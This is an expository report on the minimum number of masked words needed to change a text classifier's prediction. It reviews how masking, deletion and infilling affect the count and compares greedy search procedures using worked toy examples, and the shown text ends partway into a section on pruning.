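# How many words must be masked to change a text classifier's prediction, and what the count says about robustness

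## What is counted, and where the measure comes from

The minimum flip count of a text is the smallest number of words one must mask to change the label a classifier gives it. Masking a single adjective may change one film review's label from positive to negative, while another review keeps its label until most of its words are masked. Researchers in natural language processing have used counts of this kind for more than a decade, at first to check whether an explanation of a prediction picks out the right words, and later also as a sign of how robust a classifier is.

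### The classifiers

A text classifier assigns each text one label from a fixed list, such as positive and negative, or the names of twenty newsgroups. The classifiers in most of the later comparisons have two parts. The larger part is an encoder, a neural network that has already been trained on a large amount of ordinary text and that turns a new text into vectors (lists of numbers). The smaller part, a layer added on top, computes a score for each label from those vectors. The label with the highest score is the prediction. Fine-tuning trains both parts together on labelled examples of the task.

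Before the encoder processes a text, a tokenizer splits it into subword tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Common words usually stay whole, but a rarer word such as "overpriced" may be split into "over" and "priced". The vocabulary also contains a placeholder token that stands for no word. Masking a word replaces each of its tokens with this placeholder, so the rest of the text stays in the same position, whereas deleting the word shifts the text after it forward.

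The placeholder comes from pretraining. Google trained BERT, released in 2018, to predict hidden words. The training procedure picks 15% of the tokens in a passage, replaces most of them with the placeholder, and adjusts the network until it predicts the original tokens well. RoBERTa, a 2019 revision from Facebook AI, kept this task and used far more text. XLM-R, from the same company, extended the task to 100 languages in a single model. All three encoders processed the placeholder many times in pretraining, but ordinary fine-tuning data does not contain it.

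Their sizes differ a good deal. Zhao and Aletras (2024), in *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models*, list these figures for XLM-R and for the English versions of the other two:

| Encoder | Pretraining text | Tokens of text | Vocabulary | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Wikipedia, BookCorpus | 3.3 billion | 30,000 | 109 million |
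| RoBERTa | BookCorpus, CC-News, OpenWebText, Stories | 40 billion | 50,000 | 125 million |
| XLM-R | CC-100, web text in 100 languages | 167 billion | 250,000 | 278 million |

The tokenizers differ as well. BERT uses WordPiece, RoBERTa merges frequent sequences of bytes, and XLM-R has one vocabulary for all its languages, so the same sentence can yield a different number of tokens in each. A token is therefore not quite the same unit across encoders. Because data, size and tokenizer all change together, a difference between two encoders' flip counts is not enough by itself to show which of them caused it.

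### The definition

Let x be a text of n words and f(x) the label that the classifier predicts for it. Let S be any set of word positions in x. The minimum flip count is

k*(x) = min |S| such that f(x with the words in S masked) ≠ f(x).

The formula does not use the true label, so a misclassified text also has a flip count. When there are more than two labels, a change to any other label is a flip. Dividing k*(x) by n gives a masking fraction, which makes texts of different lengths easier to compare.

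*Faithful and Robust Local Interpretability for Textual Predictions* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2023) uses the six-word restaurant review "poor drinks, decent food, great service" as an example of a text that a sentiment model labels positive. Suppose, for simplicity, that a classifier adds up a fixed weight for each word and predicts "positive" when the total is zero or more. If "poor" weighs −2.5, "decent" and "food" +1 each, "great" +2, and the other two words 0, the total is +1.5. Masking "great" lowers the total to −0.5 and flips the label, so k* is 1 and the masking fraction is one sixth.

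Masking "decent" and "food" together also brings the total to −0.5, while masking either alone leaves it at +0.5. This pair is a minimal set because no smaller part of it flips the label. It is not a set of minimum size, since masking "great" alone also flips it. The two are easy to confuse, and some of the literature is about minimal sets where a reader might expect minimum ones.

The count also depends on the order of masking. Masking the review from the last word backwards hides "service" and then "great", which flips the label at two words. Starting from the front hides "poor" first, which raises the total to +4, and the label never flips. Even with all six words hidden, the total is zero and the label is still positive. That procedure would record the review as a never-flipping text, although its minimum flip count is 1.

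In this toy case, one can check every set by hand. Real encoders do not add up fixed weights, because a word's effect depends on the words around it, and the number of sets grows very fast. A text of 100 words has more than 75 million sets of five. Published studies therefore rarely report k*. They mostly report a greedy flip count, the number of words that a step-by-step procedure has masked when the label changes. Masking those words flips the label, so the count is an upper bound on k*, but one cannot tell from the count alone how far above k* it is.

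A lower bound on k* requires a proof, called a certificate. It establishes that no change to up to r words, masking included, can flip the prediction, so k* is at least r + 1. Many certificates, however, apply only to a specially built version of a classifier, so they do not bound k* for the ordinary fine-tuned one. When upper and lower bounds are both available for the same model and text, k* lies between them.

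### From explained web pages to decision flips

The idea predates the encoders. In 2014, Martens and Provost's *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications* addressed a problem from online advertising. Firms use classifiers to keep their advertisements off pages with adult content or hate speech, and eventually a publisher or manager wants to know why a particular page was blocked. A list of the words the classifier weights most heavily is little help when the vocabulary contains tens of thousands of words. Martens and Provost proposed explaining the decision with a set of words from the page such that removing all of them changes the predicted class but removing only some of them does not. This is the minimal set of the toy example. They listed finding a "minimum-sized" explanation separately, as one of several possible goals for a search.

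Martens and Provost used support vector machines, which treated each page as a bag of words, with a weight for each word and no word order. Removing a word meant setting its value to zero, which removed all its occurrences at once. Masking and deletion are the same in this representation because there are no positions to keep or close up. However, k* counts positions, so a word that occurs five times on a page can add up to five to k* but counts only once for Martens and Provost.

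The case study used 25,706 web pages, half of them with adult content, and 73,730 distinct words. With a limit of 30 words per explanation, the search found at least one explanation for 84% of the test pages under a linear model and 82% under a nonlinear one. The smallest explanation found for each page averaged 15.1 words for the linear model and 11.1 for the nonlinear one. These averages exclude the pages where the search found no explanation within the limit, which would have the large counts.

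Martens and Provost gave two opposite reasons why such pages can have large counts. On some pages, a great many words each supply a little evidence for the label. On others, many words each supply strong evidence, so the score stays above the threshold even after a dozen or more are removed. They also found that pages wrongly flagged as adult needed fewer words removed than pages rightly flagged, 9.2 against 15.3 under the linear model.

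Martens and Provost mainly wanted to know why a page had received the label of interest. They considered it mostly uninformative to explain why a harmless page was classified as harmless, because the explanation would be to remove everything except the few suspicious words. Still, the search found explanations for all 46 adult pages that the model had missed. On one page with 198 distinct features, removing the words "watch" and "bikini" was enough to change the prediction. The formula for k* treats flips in either direction alike, so an average over both labels mixes the two tasks.

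In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) erased parts of a neural network's input or internal state and measured what changed. Much of the work concerned single words and single dimensions of a vector, but one experiment addressed almost exactly the problem described above, finding the smallest set of words whose removal changes the label. Checking every combination was infeasible, so they trained a second network by reinforcement learning to decide whether to keep or remove each word, with a larger reward for changing the label by removing fewer words. The reward also favoured removing neighbouring words together, so the resulting sets tend to contain whole phrases and may not be the smallest.

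Li and colleagues compared a recurrent network with a memory network, which has an attention mechanism that gives some words and sentences more weight than others. The texts were TripAdvisor hotel reviews, about 120 words long on average, with separate ratings for service, rooms, value and location. Changing the recurrent network's prediction required erasing more words, and the erased passages sometimes dealt with the wrong aspect of the hotel. Li and colleagues concluded from this that the memory network was more interpretable. However, they reported sample reviews rather than average counts, and the recurrent network was also less accurate on all four aspects, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

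Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP*, used word removal to test attribution methods, which score each word by its importance to a prediction. They trained a convolutional network to sort newsgroup posts into twenty topics and scored the words of each post with two methods. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the words. A gradient method measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in each word's vector. They then removed words, starting with the highest-scoring, and tracked the network's accuracy. Accuracy fell faster when the words were ranked by relevance propagation, which they took as evidence that this method had found the words that matter.

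Arras and colleagues called their procedure "word deletion", but they set a word's vector to zero and left its position in place, so it is a kind of masking as this report uses the term. They removed a fixed number of words and measured accuracy over all the texts together, rather than recording a count for each text. If every text is classified correctly at the start, the loss of accuracy after k removals is the share of texts whose label then differs from the original. This is nearly the same as the share with a flip count of k or less, which also includes texts that flipped and then flipped back.

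Nguyen (2018), in *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, applied the count to individual texts. The "switching point" is the number of words that must be deleted, most important first, before the predicted class changes, divided by the length of the document. A value of 0.10 means that a tenth of the words had to be deleted. Unlike the approach of Arras and colleagues, this measure needs only the prediction and not the true labels, which are often missing when a classifier is in use.

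Nguyen's results show how much the switching point depends on the order in which words are deleted. For the same small neural network on the same film reviews, the average switching point was 0.68 when words were deleted in random order and 0.06 when they were deleted in order of each word's effect when deleted alone. On posts about Christianity and atheism, the corresponding values were 0.89 and 0.27. Nguyen suggests that the tasks may differ because a few words can settle the sentiment of a review, whereas evidence about a topic tends to be spread over more of the text. The switching point also rose with the classifier's confidence. This relationship was strong for film reviews, with a rank correlation of about 0.81 under the better orderings.

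A year later Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, applied the same test to attention weights, which many researchers had been reading as a ranking of the words by importance. They reasoned that if the ranking is right, its top items should be close to the smallest set whose removal changes the label. They removed items from the top down until the label changed, which they called a decision flip. Finding the true minimum would have taken too much computation, so they compared attention with other rankings. If another ranking flipped the label with fewer items, the attention ranking had not given the smallest set. A ranking by gradients often did so. For every model with a contextualizing layer, which lets a word's vector absorb information from its neighbours, the gradient ranking flipped the label with fewer items on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention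 ranking did.

Serrano and Smith had not expected flips to come so late. Their datasets had five or ten labels, which should make the original label easy to change. Yet in their main model, removing the single item with the highest attention flipped fewer than one text in six, and for several combinations of model, dataset and ranking, the median text kept its label until all or nearly all of the items were removed. These results exclude texts whose label never changed, even after the last item was removed. Including them would make the results even more extreme.

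Serrano and Smith, however, zeroed attention weights rather than removing words. The inputs to the attention layer were already vectors for words or sentences in context. In a recurrent network, such a vector can carry information from the whole text, so removing it does not necessarily remove what the word contributed. Serrano and Smith tested this by narrowing the context. Predictions flipped after far fewer weights were zeroed when each word's vector could draw only on its near neighbours, and after fewer still when it could draw on none. The large fractions needed with full context therefore partly reflect how widely the network spreads information. None of the models was a BERT-type encoder, and the fractions do not carry over to counts of masked words.

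Later work has also loosened the criterion. Lopardo and colleagues look for the smallest set of words whose removal lowers the model's average confidence by a chosen proportion, 15% by default. Removing those words may not change the label, so the size of the set is not the number of words needed to flip the prediction, though the two numbers look alike in a table of results.

### Whether a small count is good

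Martens and Provost, Arras and colleagues, and Nguyen all removed words to explain predictions or to test explanations. For both purposes, a lower count is better. A manager can take in an explanation of six words but not one of sixty. Among attribution methods applied to the same classifier, the one that changes the prediction by removing the fewest words has come closest to finding the smallest set that would change it, so Nguyen treats a lower switching point as a better score.

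When the same masking method is used on different classifiers, a low count can suggest a weak classifier rather than a good method. If one model changes its label after two words are masked and another only after twenty, the second seems more robust. Serrano and Smith drew a similar conclusion in passing. Their models without a contextualizing layer changed their predictions early, in most cases even when items were removed in random order, and they took this as a sign of "more brittle decision boundaries".

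Li and colleagues also compared classifiers, and they preferred the one that needed fewer erased words. In a footnote they relate their method to adversarial examples, which are small changes to an input that fool a model but that a human reader hardly notices. They write that adversarial examples expose a model's flaws, whereas erasure is meant to show how it reaches a decision. On their reading, if a model keeps its label after twenty words are erased, its decision is hard to trace to particular words, whereas a study of robustness would count the same result as a strength.

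## What takes the place of a hidden word

Finding the minimum flip count requires comparing a text's label before and after masking. A classifier cannot process a text with gaps, so each hidden word must be either replaced or deleted. This choice is part of the count's definition because hiding the same words can flip the label with one replacement but not with another.

### Four replacements

Replacing "great" with the mask token in the restaurant review "poor drinks, decent food, great service" gives the encoder "poor drinks, decent food, □ service", where □ is the placeholder from pretraining. The placeholder isn't neutral, because the encoder learned to predict missing words and its vector for □ therefore carries some information about the missing word from the words around it. If the prediction flips, either "great" was important evidence for the original label or the placeholder itself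 pushes the score towards the other label.

Replacing a word with the unknown-word token also preserves its position in the sequence. Vocabularies include this token for text that the tokenizer cannot otherwise represent. BERT's tokenizer rarely uses it, and RoBERTa's almost never does, because it can represent any sequence of bytes. A flipped prediction therefore shows how the classifier responds to a token that was rare in its training, or nearly absent in RoBERTa's case.

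Deletion gives the encoder "poor drinks, decent food, service". Every token is familiar, but the grammar is worse. Deletion can also produce a fluent text with a different meaning. Without "hardly", "hardly a great film" becomes "a great film", and a classifier that changes its label to positive has classified the new text correctly.

Finally, a language model can replace "great" with a plausible word, such as "good" or "slow". The classifier then receives ordinary text, and a flip shows that the label depends on the difference between "great" and that substitute. Changing "great service" to "slow service" adds a complaint as well as removing praise, so the complaint may have caused the flip. Averaging over many substitutes makes the result depend less on any one of them, but the procedure is then close to rewriting the text, which is a different test.

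*Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) trains networks to pick out a small part of the input that is sufficient for the prediction. It distinguishes three meanings of "sufficient", depending on what fills the other positions: fixed values, values drawn at random from a distribution, or values an attack chooses to change the prediction. The same distinction applies to flip counts. If an attack can choose any filler from a list, the minimum flip count is no higher than with any single fixed filler from that list, because the attack can always choose that filler.

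### One short review, word by word

In *Robust Infidelity*, Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) use the example "The beautiful images and solemn words", an excerpt from a film review in SST-2, a standard set of sentences labelled positive or negative. The classifier labels the excerpt positive with a score of about 99%. They rank its words with integrated gradients, an attribution method that adds up the gradients along a path from a blank input to the actual text. They then hide the words in that order, once by replacing each word with the unknown-word token and once by deleting it.

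| Words hidden so far | Positive score, unknown-word token | Positive score, deletion |
|---|---|---|
| none | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| beautiful | 97.6% | 98.6% |
| beautiful, images | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| beautiful, images, solemn | 71.7% | 88.0% |
| beautiful, images, solemn, The | 86.0% | 94.2% |
| beautiful, images, solemn, The, and | 94.8% | 94.6% |

The label doesn't flip in either run. With the unknown-word token, hiding the three top-ranked words lowers the score to 71.7%, and then also hiding "The" and "and" raises it to almost 95%. Neither word expresses an opinion, so the rise is hard to explain as a loss of negative evidence.

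The deletion run shows that the unknown-word token is not the only cause. It ends with one ordinary word, "words", which the classifier labels positive with a score of 94.6%. This classifier apparently labels a nearly empty text positive, much as the toy classifier did when all six words of the restaurant review were gone.

The two runs differ most after three words, by 16.3 points. On a review with a less confident starting score, a gap that large could mean that only one of the replacements flips the prediction. The result also does not show that the text is impossible to flip, because each run tested only five of the 63 possible sets of words in a six-word text.

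### Texts unlike any in training

A text is out-of-distribution for a classifier when it is not the kind of data the classifier was trained on. Heavily masked texts are an obvious example. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023) points out that masking a whole text goes far beyond the small share of tokens masked in pretraining, and that the network is likely to forget the mask token during fine-tuning.

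Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that when masking changes a particular trained model's prediction, replacing the words is clearly the cause. They therefore find too weak the usual objection that one cannot tell whether the prediction changed because information disappeared or because the input became strange. Training the model on such inputs might have changed its response, but would also have made it a different model.

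Their own objection is that people expect a word's importance to reflect what the model learned from data, but on inputs unlike the training data, the model's response depends heavily on things nobody meant to measure, such as the network's random initial weights.

Hase and colleagues imagine a BERT classifier trained on single words from a sentiment dictionary. Masking any of these words leaves the same input, a single placeholder that never appeared in the classifier's training. If the classifier happens to label that placeholder positive, the words it labels negative all have a flip count of one and the words it labels positive never flip. Another training run on the same dictionary could reverse this, so the counts would be correct for each model but contain no information about the words.

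### How much the replacement matters

Hase and colleagues also compared replacements directly. They trained BERT and RoBERTa classifiers with ten random seeds each on SST-2 and on SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. They then measured accuracy on test texts after removing a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens in one of five ways: substituting the mask token, deleting the token, averaging the predictions over words supplied by a language model, replacing the token's vector with zeros, or changing the attention mask so that no other position could draw on the token. They did not test the unknown-word token.

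Hiding words with the attention mask or the mask token preserved accuracy best. The better of these two beat the best of the other three methods by up to 5.48 points for RoBERTa on SNLI, but by at most 1.61 points for BERT on SNLI. For BERT on SST-2, zero vectors were up to 10.45 points worse than the mask token. Averaging over replacement words from a language model was often more than 10 points worse than the best method.

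Because every method removed the same tokens, the differences must come from the replacements. Hase and colleagues treat lower accuracy as a sign that the texts are further from the training data. The language model's replacements may also lower accuracy by reversing the review's opinion, since the model supplies most of the text when 80% of a review is missing.

In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) measured how much accuracy BERT classifiers lose as more words go missing. They used three tasks: film-review sentences (SST), sentence pairs like those in SNLI (e-SNLI), and questions about paragraphs (MultiRC). To test heavy deletions, they used LIME, an attribution method that deletes random sets of words, about half the text on average, and estimates each word's importance from the resulting scores. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

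| Change to the text | SST | e-SNLI | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting one word | 3.52 | 4.92 | 1.10 |
| Replacing one word with BERT's suggestions | 2.20 | 4.86 | 0.24 |
| Deleting about half the words | 16.38 | 25.74 | 17.85 |

Pham and colleagues conclude that the unnaturalness of a text with one missing word does little harm, and they question whether the word needs a natural replacement. Their figures measure the loss of accuracy, however, and the share of labels that changed is at least as large. It may be larger, because some wrong labels can become right. The deleted words also included unimportant ones, so the 3.52-point loss does not measure how many texts would flip if they lost their most important word.

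With half the words hidden, the classifier has lost much of its evidence, and the text has also become very odd. The accuracy figures cannot separate these two effects. A flip after hiding one or two words in a long text is therefore easier to interpret than a flip after hiding most of the words. Short texts are harder to judge. Crothers and colleagues found that on SST-2, where their texts averaged about 12 tokens, masking just two important tokens moved the encoder's vectors far from those of ordinary texts.

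### Why infilling understates predictable words

A language model can fill the gap with a sensible word, so that the classifier receives natural text. Input marginalization, a method from 2020, does this one word at a time. BERT assigns a probability to each possible substitute for the hidden word. The method then averages the classifier's scores for the substitutes, weighted by these probabilities. The word's importance is the difference between the original score and this average.

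The weakness is that the original word is usually among the substitutes. Let q be the probability that BERT gives to the original word, s the classifier's score for its label on the original text, and t the average score over all other substitutes. The score after hiding the word is

qs + (1 − q)t,

so the drop is (1 − q)(s − t). Scores lie between 0 and 1, which means that the drop cannot exceed 1 − q. Pham and colleagues found that when BERT's first choice was the original word, it gave that word an average probability of at least 0.81, which leaves a drop of at most 0.19. (The published method compares log-odds rather than probabilities, so the limit takes a different form there.)

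One example from Pham and colleagues is the phrase "a good stepping stone for director Sprecher". BERT gives "stepping" a probability of 0.98 in that position, and the word's importance score is near zero, although human annotators had marked it as important. The score stayed near zero when the researchers replaced the weights of the classifier's final layer with random ones, so it reflected how predictable the word was, regardless of how the classifier used it.

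The same arithmetic can make a flip impossible. With two labels, the averaged score has to fall below 0.5 to change the prediction. If s is 0.95 and q is 0.82, the first term alone is about 0.78, so the prediction stays the same however the classifier responds to the other substitutes. Using only BERT's first choice does not help, because that choice is often the hidden word itself. Pham and colleagues found that the two matched about 49% of the time on SST, 59% on e-SNLI and 65% on MultiRC. In those cases the word is counted as masked, but the text does not change. One could forbid the original word, but when that word is highly predictable, the other candidates all have tiny probabilities, and the resulting text may be as odd as one with a placeholder.

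Infilling helped when many words were missing. Pham and colleagues used BERT to fill the gaps in texts from which LIME had removed about half the words. They tested the resulting word rankings by removing the top-ranked words from SST-2 and retraining the classifier on the remaining text. With the top 30% removed, accuracy fell to 70.8% under the new ranking and to 77.5% under ordinary LIME, which suggests that the new ranking found more of the useful words. But it agreed slightly less with human annotators.

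They also found that a ranking scores better when the test replaces words the same way the ranking method did. They removed up to 20% of the words of each SST-2 text in order of importance and measured the area under the curve of the classifier's confidence, where a smaller area means a better ranking. When the test deleted words, the ranking based on deletion had the smaller area, 0.424 against 0.473 for input marginalization. When BERT replaced the words, input marginalization had the smaller area, 0.492 against 0.507 for deletion. Flip counts can have the same bias when used to compare attribution methods.

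### Training with masked texts

Another approach is to keep the placeholder and train the classifier on texts that contain it. Hase and colleagues doubled each training batch by adding a copy of every text with only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens kept and its label unchanged. Accuracy on complete texts fell by 0.7 points on average across six datasets. For BERT on SNLI, accuracy on texts with removed tokens rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between replacements almost disappeared.

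This training also changed how much the classifier's confidence fell when tokens were removed. Hase and colleagues searched for the tokens whose removal lowered confidence most and averaged the drop over removals of 5% to 50% of the text. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about passages, the drop was 72.8 points for ordinary classifiers and 47.8 for those trained with masked copies. On SNLI it barely changed, from 88.0 to 86.2. They attribute such differences to ordinary classifiers being unfamiliar with incomplete inputs, which makes it easier to find a set of tokens that pushes their confidence to an extreme. Flip counts should therefore rise after this training, at least on datasets like BoolQ, but the study reports confidence rather than flips. Part of the difference may also come from a change in what evidence the classifier uses, since practice with incomplete texts could teach it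 to use evidence it would otherwise ignore.

Madsen and colleagues' masked fine-tuning leaves half of each batch intact. For each text in the other half, it draws a masking rate between 0% and 100% and masks that share of the tokens at random. They tested this on RoBERTa in two sizes, with 16 datasets and five random seeds, and found no loss of performance on complete texts. Training took up to about twice as many passes through the data, and some runs of the larger model failed to converge on two synthetic question-answering sets.

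One check used fully masked texts, which keep nothing of the original except its length. On these, a sensible classifier should do at least as well as one that always predicts the most frequent label. Classifiers with ordinary fine-tuning did worse than that, while those with masked fine-tuning reached that level. This matters for texts whose prediction never flips, because a full masking run ends with whatever label the classifier gives to a row of placeholders. A text that started with a different label must have flipped by then, but one that started with that label may never flip. After masked fine-tuning, the final label at least reflects how common each label was in the training data.

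A second check compared the network's internal values on masked test texts with those on masked validation texts. The test texts consistently fell within the normal range only with masked fine-tuning, and even then a few datasets were exceptions at 100% masking. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that such a statistical test can detect unfamiliar inputs but cannot prove that inputs are familiar.

A count from a classifier fine-tuned on texts with masked words is easier to interpret, but it does not apply to the ordinary classifier trained on the same data. Madsen and colleagues propose deploying the masked-trained classifier instead, since it performs as well on complete texts. That helps someone building a new system, but not someone who wants to know how robust an existing one is.

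More recent studies have trained with masks for other purposes, mainly to improve accuracy, and the gains on complete texts are small or absent. In *Token Masking Improves Transformer-Based Text Classification*, Xu, Bowen and Taheri (2025) masked random tokens while training multilingual BERT and two small generative models. When the task was to classify the sentiment of posts mixing Spanish and English, masking 10% of the tokens raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.510 to 0.527 for multilingual BERT and from 0.492 to 0.540 for Qwen2.5-0.5B. Masking 50% lowered the Qwen model's score to 0.457. They report only one score for each setting, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

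*KCLarity at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) reports no clear benefit from masking people's names when training RoBERTa to judge how clearly politicians answer questions. Average F1 was 0.585 without masking, and 0.570 and 0.566 with two versions of masking. The paper notes that names can help track who is meant, and that masking might still help with interviews from other sources.

Ming, Menke and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations*, used a more informative placeholder. Their classifier identifies the type of a medical study, such as a randomized trial, and should not depend on which disease or drug the study concerns. In half of the training texts, they replaced such terms with markers for their category, such as "disorder" or "chemical". They report that this masking, combined with training that discourages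 the use of topic, can make a classifier more robust to changes of topic without the usual loss of accuracy. They did not measure flip counts, but a flip with such a marker would have a narrower meaning than one with a blank placeholder. It would show that the label depended on which drug the text named, since the marker still indicates that the text mentioned a drug.

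## Greedy procedures for finding the count

Most published counts come from greedy searches, which repeatedly mask the remaining word with the highest importance score until the label changes.

### Three procedures and their cost

Static greedy scores all the words once, on the original text, and then masks them in order of score. In the pseudocode, f(x) is the label the classifier predicts for text x, and S is the set of masked words.

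```
static_greedy(x):
    y = f(x)
    rank the words of x by their importance to y, highest first
    S = {}
    for each word w in the ranking:
        add w to S
        if f(x with S masked) ≠ y: return S
    return "never flips"
```

The ranking can come from any attribution method. In *A Comparison of Instance-level Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data*, Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2020) built two searches of this kind, one on LIME and one on SHAP. Both LIME and SHAP estimate a word's importance from randomly altered copies of the text.

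Adaptive greedy scores the remaining words again after every mask, so each choice takes account of the words already hidden.

```
adaptive_greedy(x):
    y = f(x)
    S = {}
    while some word is still visible:
        for each visible word w:
            p(w) = probability of y with S and w masked
        add the word with the lowest p(w) to S
        if f(x with S masked) ≠ y: return S
    return "never flips"
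```

Pruning starts from a set that flips the label and tries to put words back.

```
prune(x, S):
    y = f(x)
    repeat:
        for each word w in S:
            if f(x with S except w masked) ≠ y: remove w from S
    until a full pass restores no word
    return S
```

Pruning never raises the count. Masking the words that remain still flips the label, so the pruned count is also an upper bound on the minimum flip count k*.

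The table gives the number of model calls for a text of n words whose label flips after k masks.

| Procedure | Model calls | n = 100, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Static greedy, words scored by masking each one alone | 1 + n + k | 111 |
| Static greedy, words scored by gradients | 1 + k, plus one backward pass | 11, plus one backward pass |
| Adaptive greedy | 1 + kn − k(k − 1)/2 | 956 |
| Pruning, one pass | k | 10 |

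For a text of n words, adaptive greedy makes n calls to the classifier to choose the first word, n − 1 to choose the second, and so on. Checking the label takes no extra calls, because the search has already run the classifier on the text it chooses. Texts whose label never flips take the most calls. A 100-word text of this kind takes 5,051 with adaptive greedy and 201 with static greedy. Pruning takes few calls by comparison, and it can skip the last word masked, because the label had not flipped before that word was masked.

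*CRank* (Chen and Liu, 2021) gives an example in which the extra calls lead to a smaller count. A convolutional network labels the fragment "or doing last year's taxes with your ex-wife" with a confidence of 0.96. Masking "taxes" alone lowers this to 0.71, masking "year's" alone to 0.84, and masking "ex-wife" alone to 0.88. Static greedy therefore masks "taxes" and then "year's", which leaves the confidence at 0.62 and the label unchanged. Masking "taxes" and "ex-wife" lowers it to 0.49, which flips the label. Adaptive greedy would stop at two words because, after masking "taxes", it tests the effect of also masking each remaining word.

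Chen and Liu then compared the two searches on convolutional and recurrent networks, using three datasets. They misspelled the chosen words so that the networks no longer recognised them, which is close to replacing them with the unknown-word token. With a limit on the number of words changed, static greedy flipped 66.87% of the texts, averaging 102 calls per success, and adaptive greedy flipped 78.30%, averaging 253. The two searches changed almost the same share of words, 11.81% for static and 11.41% for adaptive. These averages may understate the adaptive search's advantage, because it succeeded on more texts, probably including harder ones.

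*Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) reports a larger difference in the number of words changed. They attacked a BERT classifier of Yelp reviews by swapping words for near-synonyms, and compared the searches on texts that every search had flipped. Static greedy changed 6.48% of the words when it ranked them by the effect of replacing each with the unknown-word token, compared with 3.41% for adaptive greedy and 8.18% for random order. The static search made 187 calls to the classifier per successful attack, and the adaptive one made 810. Many words had no acceptable substitute, a limit that masking doesn't have, so the difference between static and adaptive greedy may not be the same for masking.

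### How the words are ranked

Five kinds of ranking are common in this literature.

| Ranking | Score of a word | Cost for one text |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out (also called occlusion or word omission) | Fall in the predicted label's probability when that word alone is hidden | n + 1 calls |
| Gradient | Sensitivity of the label's score to small changes in the word's vector | One forward and one backward pass |
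| Integrated gradients | The gradient averaged along a path from a blank input to the text, times the change in the word's vector | One forward and one backward pass per step of the path |
| SHAP | The word's average contribution over all the orders in which one could add the words | One call per sampled copy of the text |
| Attention | The weight an attention layer gives the word's vector, sometimes times its gradient | One forward pass, plus a backward pass for the gradient |

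In symbols, the leave-one-out score of word i is p(y | x) − p(y | x with word i hidden), where y is the original label. For integrated gradients, let v be the vectors of the text, v′ those of the blank input and F the score of label y. The score of word i is then

(vᵢ − v′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(v′ + t(v − v′))/∂vᵢ dt,

which a program approximates by averaging the gradient at a number of points between t = 0 and t = 1.

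Some gradient rankings use only the length of the gradient and ignore its sign. In the toy restaurant review, such a ranking would put "poor" first because it has the largest weight in absolute value. The search would then record the text as never flipping, as masking from the front did.

Encoders also need a rule for words that the tokenizer splits. Leave-one-out can hide all the pieces of a word together, but a gradient method gives each piece its own score. Yoo and colleagues averaged these scores. Adding them up would favour words with many pieces.

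### A four-word example

Suppose that a text has four words, a, b, c and d, each equal to 1 if visible and 0 if masked. The classifier computes

score = 2(a or b) + c + 0.9d − 1.95

and predicts "positive" when the score is above zero. The term "a or b" equals 1 as long as at least one of the two is visible. They might be "superb" and "wonderful" in a review that needs only one such word to count as praise.

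With all four words visible the score is 1.95. Masking c alone lowers it by 1 and masking d alone by 0.9. Masking a alone changes nothing because b is still visible, and the same is true the other way round. Leave-one-out therefore ranks c first and d second, with a and b tied at zero. If the leftmost word wins a tie, static greedy goes through these steps:

| Words masked | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|
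| none | 1.95 | positive |
| c | 0.95 | positive |
| c, d | 0.05 | positive |
| c, d, a | 0.05 | positive |
| c, d, a, b | −1.95 | negative |

Adaptive greedy makes the same choices. After it masks c, the scores of a and b are still zero and the score of d is still 0.9. The score of b rises to 2 only after a is masked, when b is the only word left. Both searches give a count of 4.

Pruning then restores c, which raises the score to −0.95, and d, which raises it to −0.05. The label stays negative both times. Restoring a or b would bring the score back to 1.95, so both stay masked and the count is 2. This is the true minimum, because no single mask flips the label.

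The cause is redundant evidence. Leave-one-out scores a word by how much the classifier's output changes when only that word is masked, so a word scores low if other visible words provide the same evidence. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, give the example "This movie is great, superb and beautiful", where removing any one of the three adjectives need not change the prediction. Redundancy raises the greedy count partly by raising k* itself, since the search has to mask every duplicate. It also leads the search to mask weaker words first, and pruning undoes only this second effect.

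Greedy search finds the minimum count when the words' effects on the score don't interact. Ramon and colleagues note that the search of Martens and Provost always does so for a linear model, which adds up fixed weights, because removing the k largest contributions lowers the score at least as much as removing any other k.

SHAP handles the redundant pair better. It averages each word's contribution over every order in which the four words can be added to an empty text. Word a contributes 2 when it comes before b and nothing when it comes after, so its average is 1. The scores are 1 for a, b and c, and 0.9 for d. If the leftmost word wins ties, static greedy masks a and b and reports 2. If c comes before either of them, it reports 3. Integrated gradients give the same four scores if one writes "a or b" as a + b − ab. The plain gradient at the full text is zero for both a and b, as are their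 leave-one-out scores.

Another approach is to score sets of words directly. Lopardo and colleagues, who look for a drop in confidence rather than a flip, make about 3,000 copies of the text and perturb each word in each copy with probability one half. They then estimate the effect of a set by averaging the confidence over the copies that lack all its words. This would clearly show the joint effect of a and b, and the number of model calls doesn't grow with the length of the text. The estimates are rough for large sets, however, because on average only about three of 3,000 copies lack all the words of a given set of ten.

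### Sets that pruning cannot shrink

In the four-word example, pruning reached the true minimum because every set that flips the label contains both a and b. Adding a fifth word, e, is enough to change this:

score = 2(a or b) + c + 0.9d + 0.8e − 2.75.

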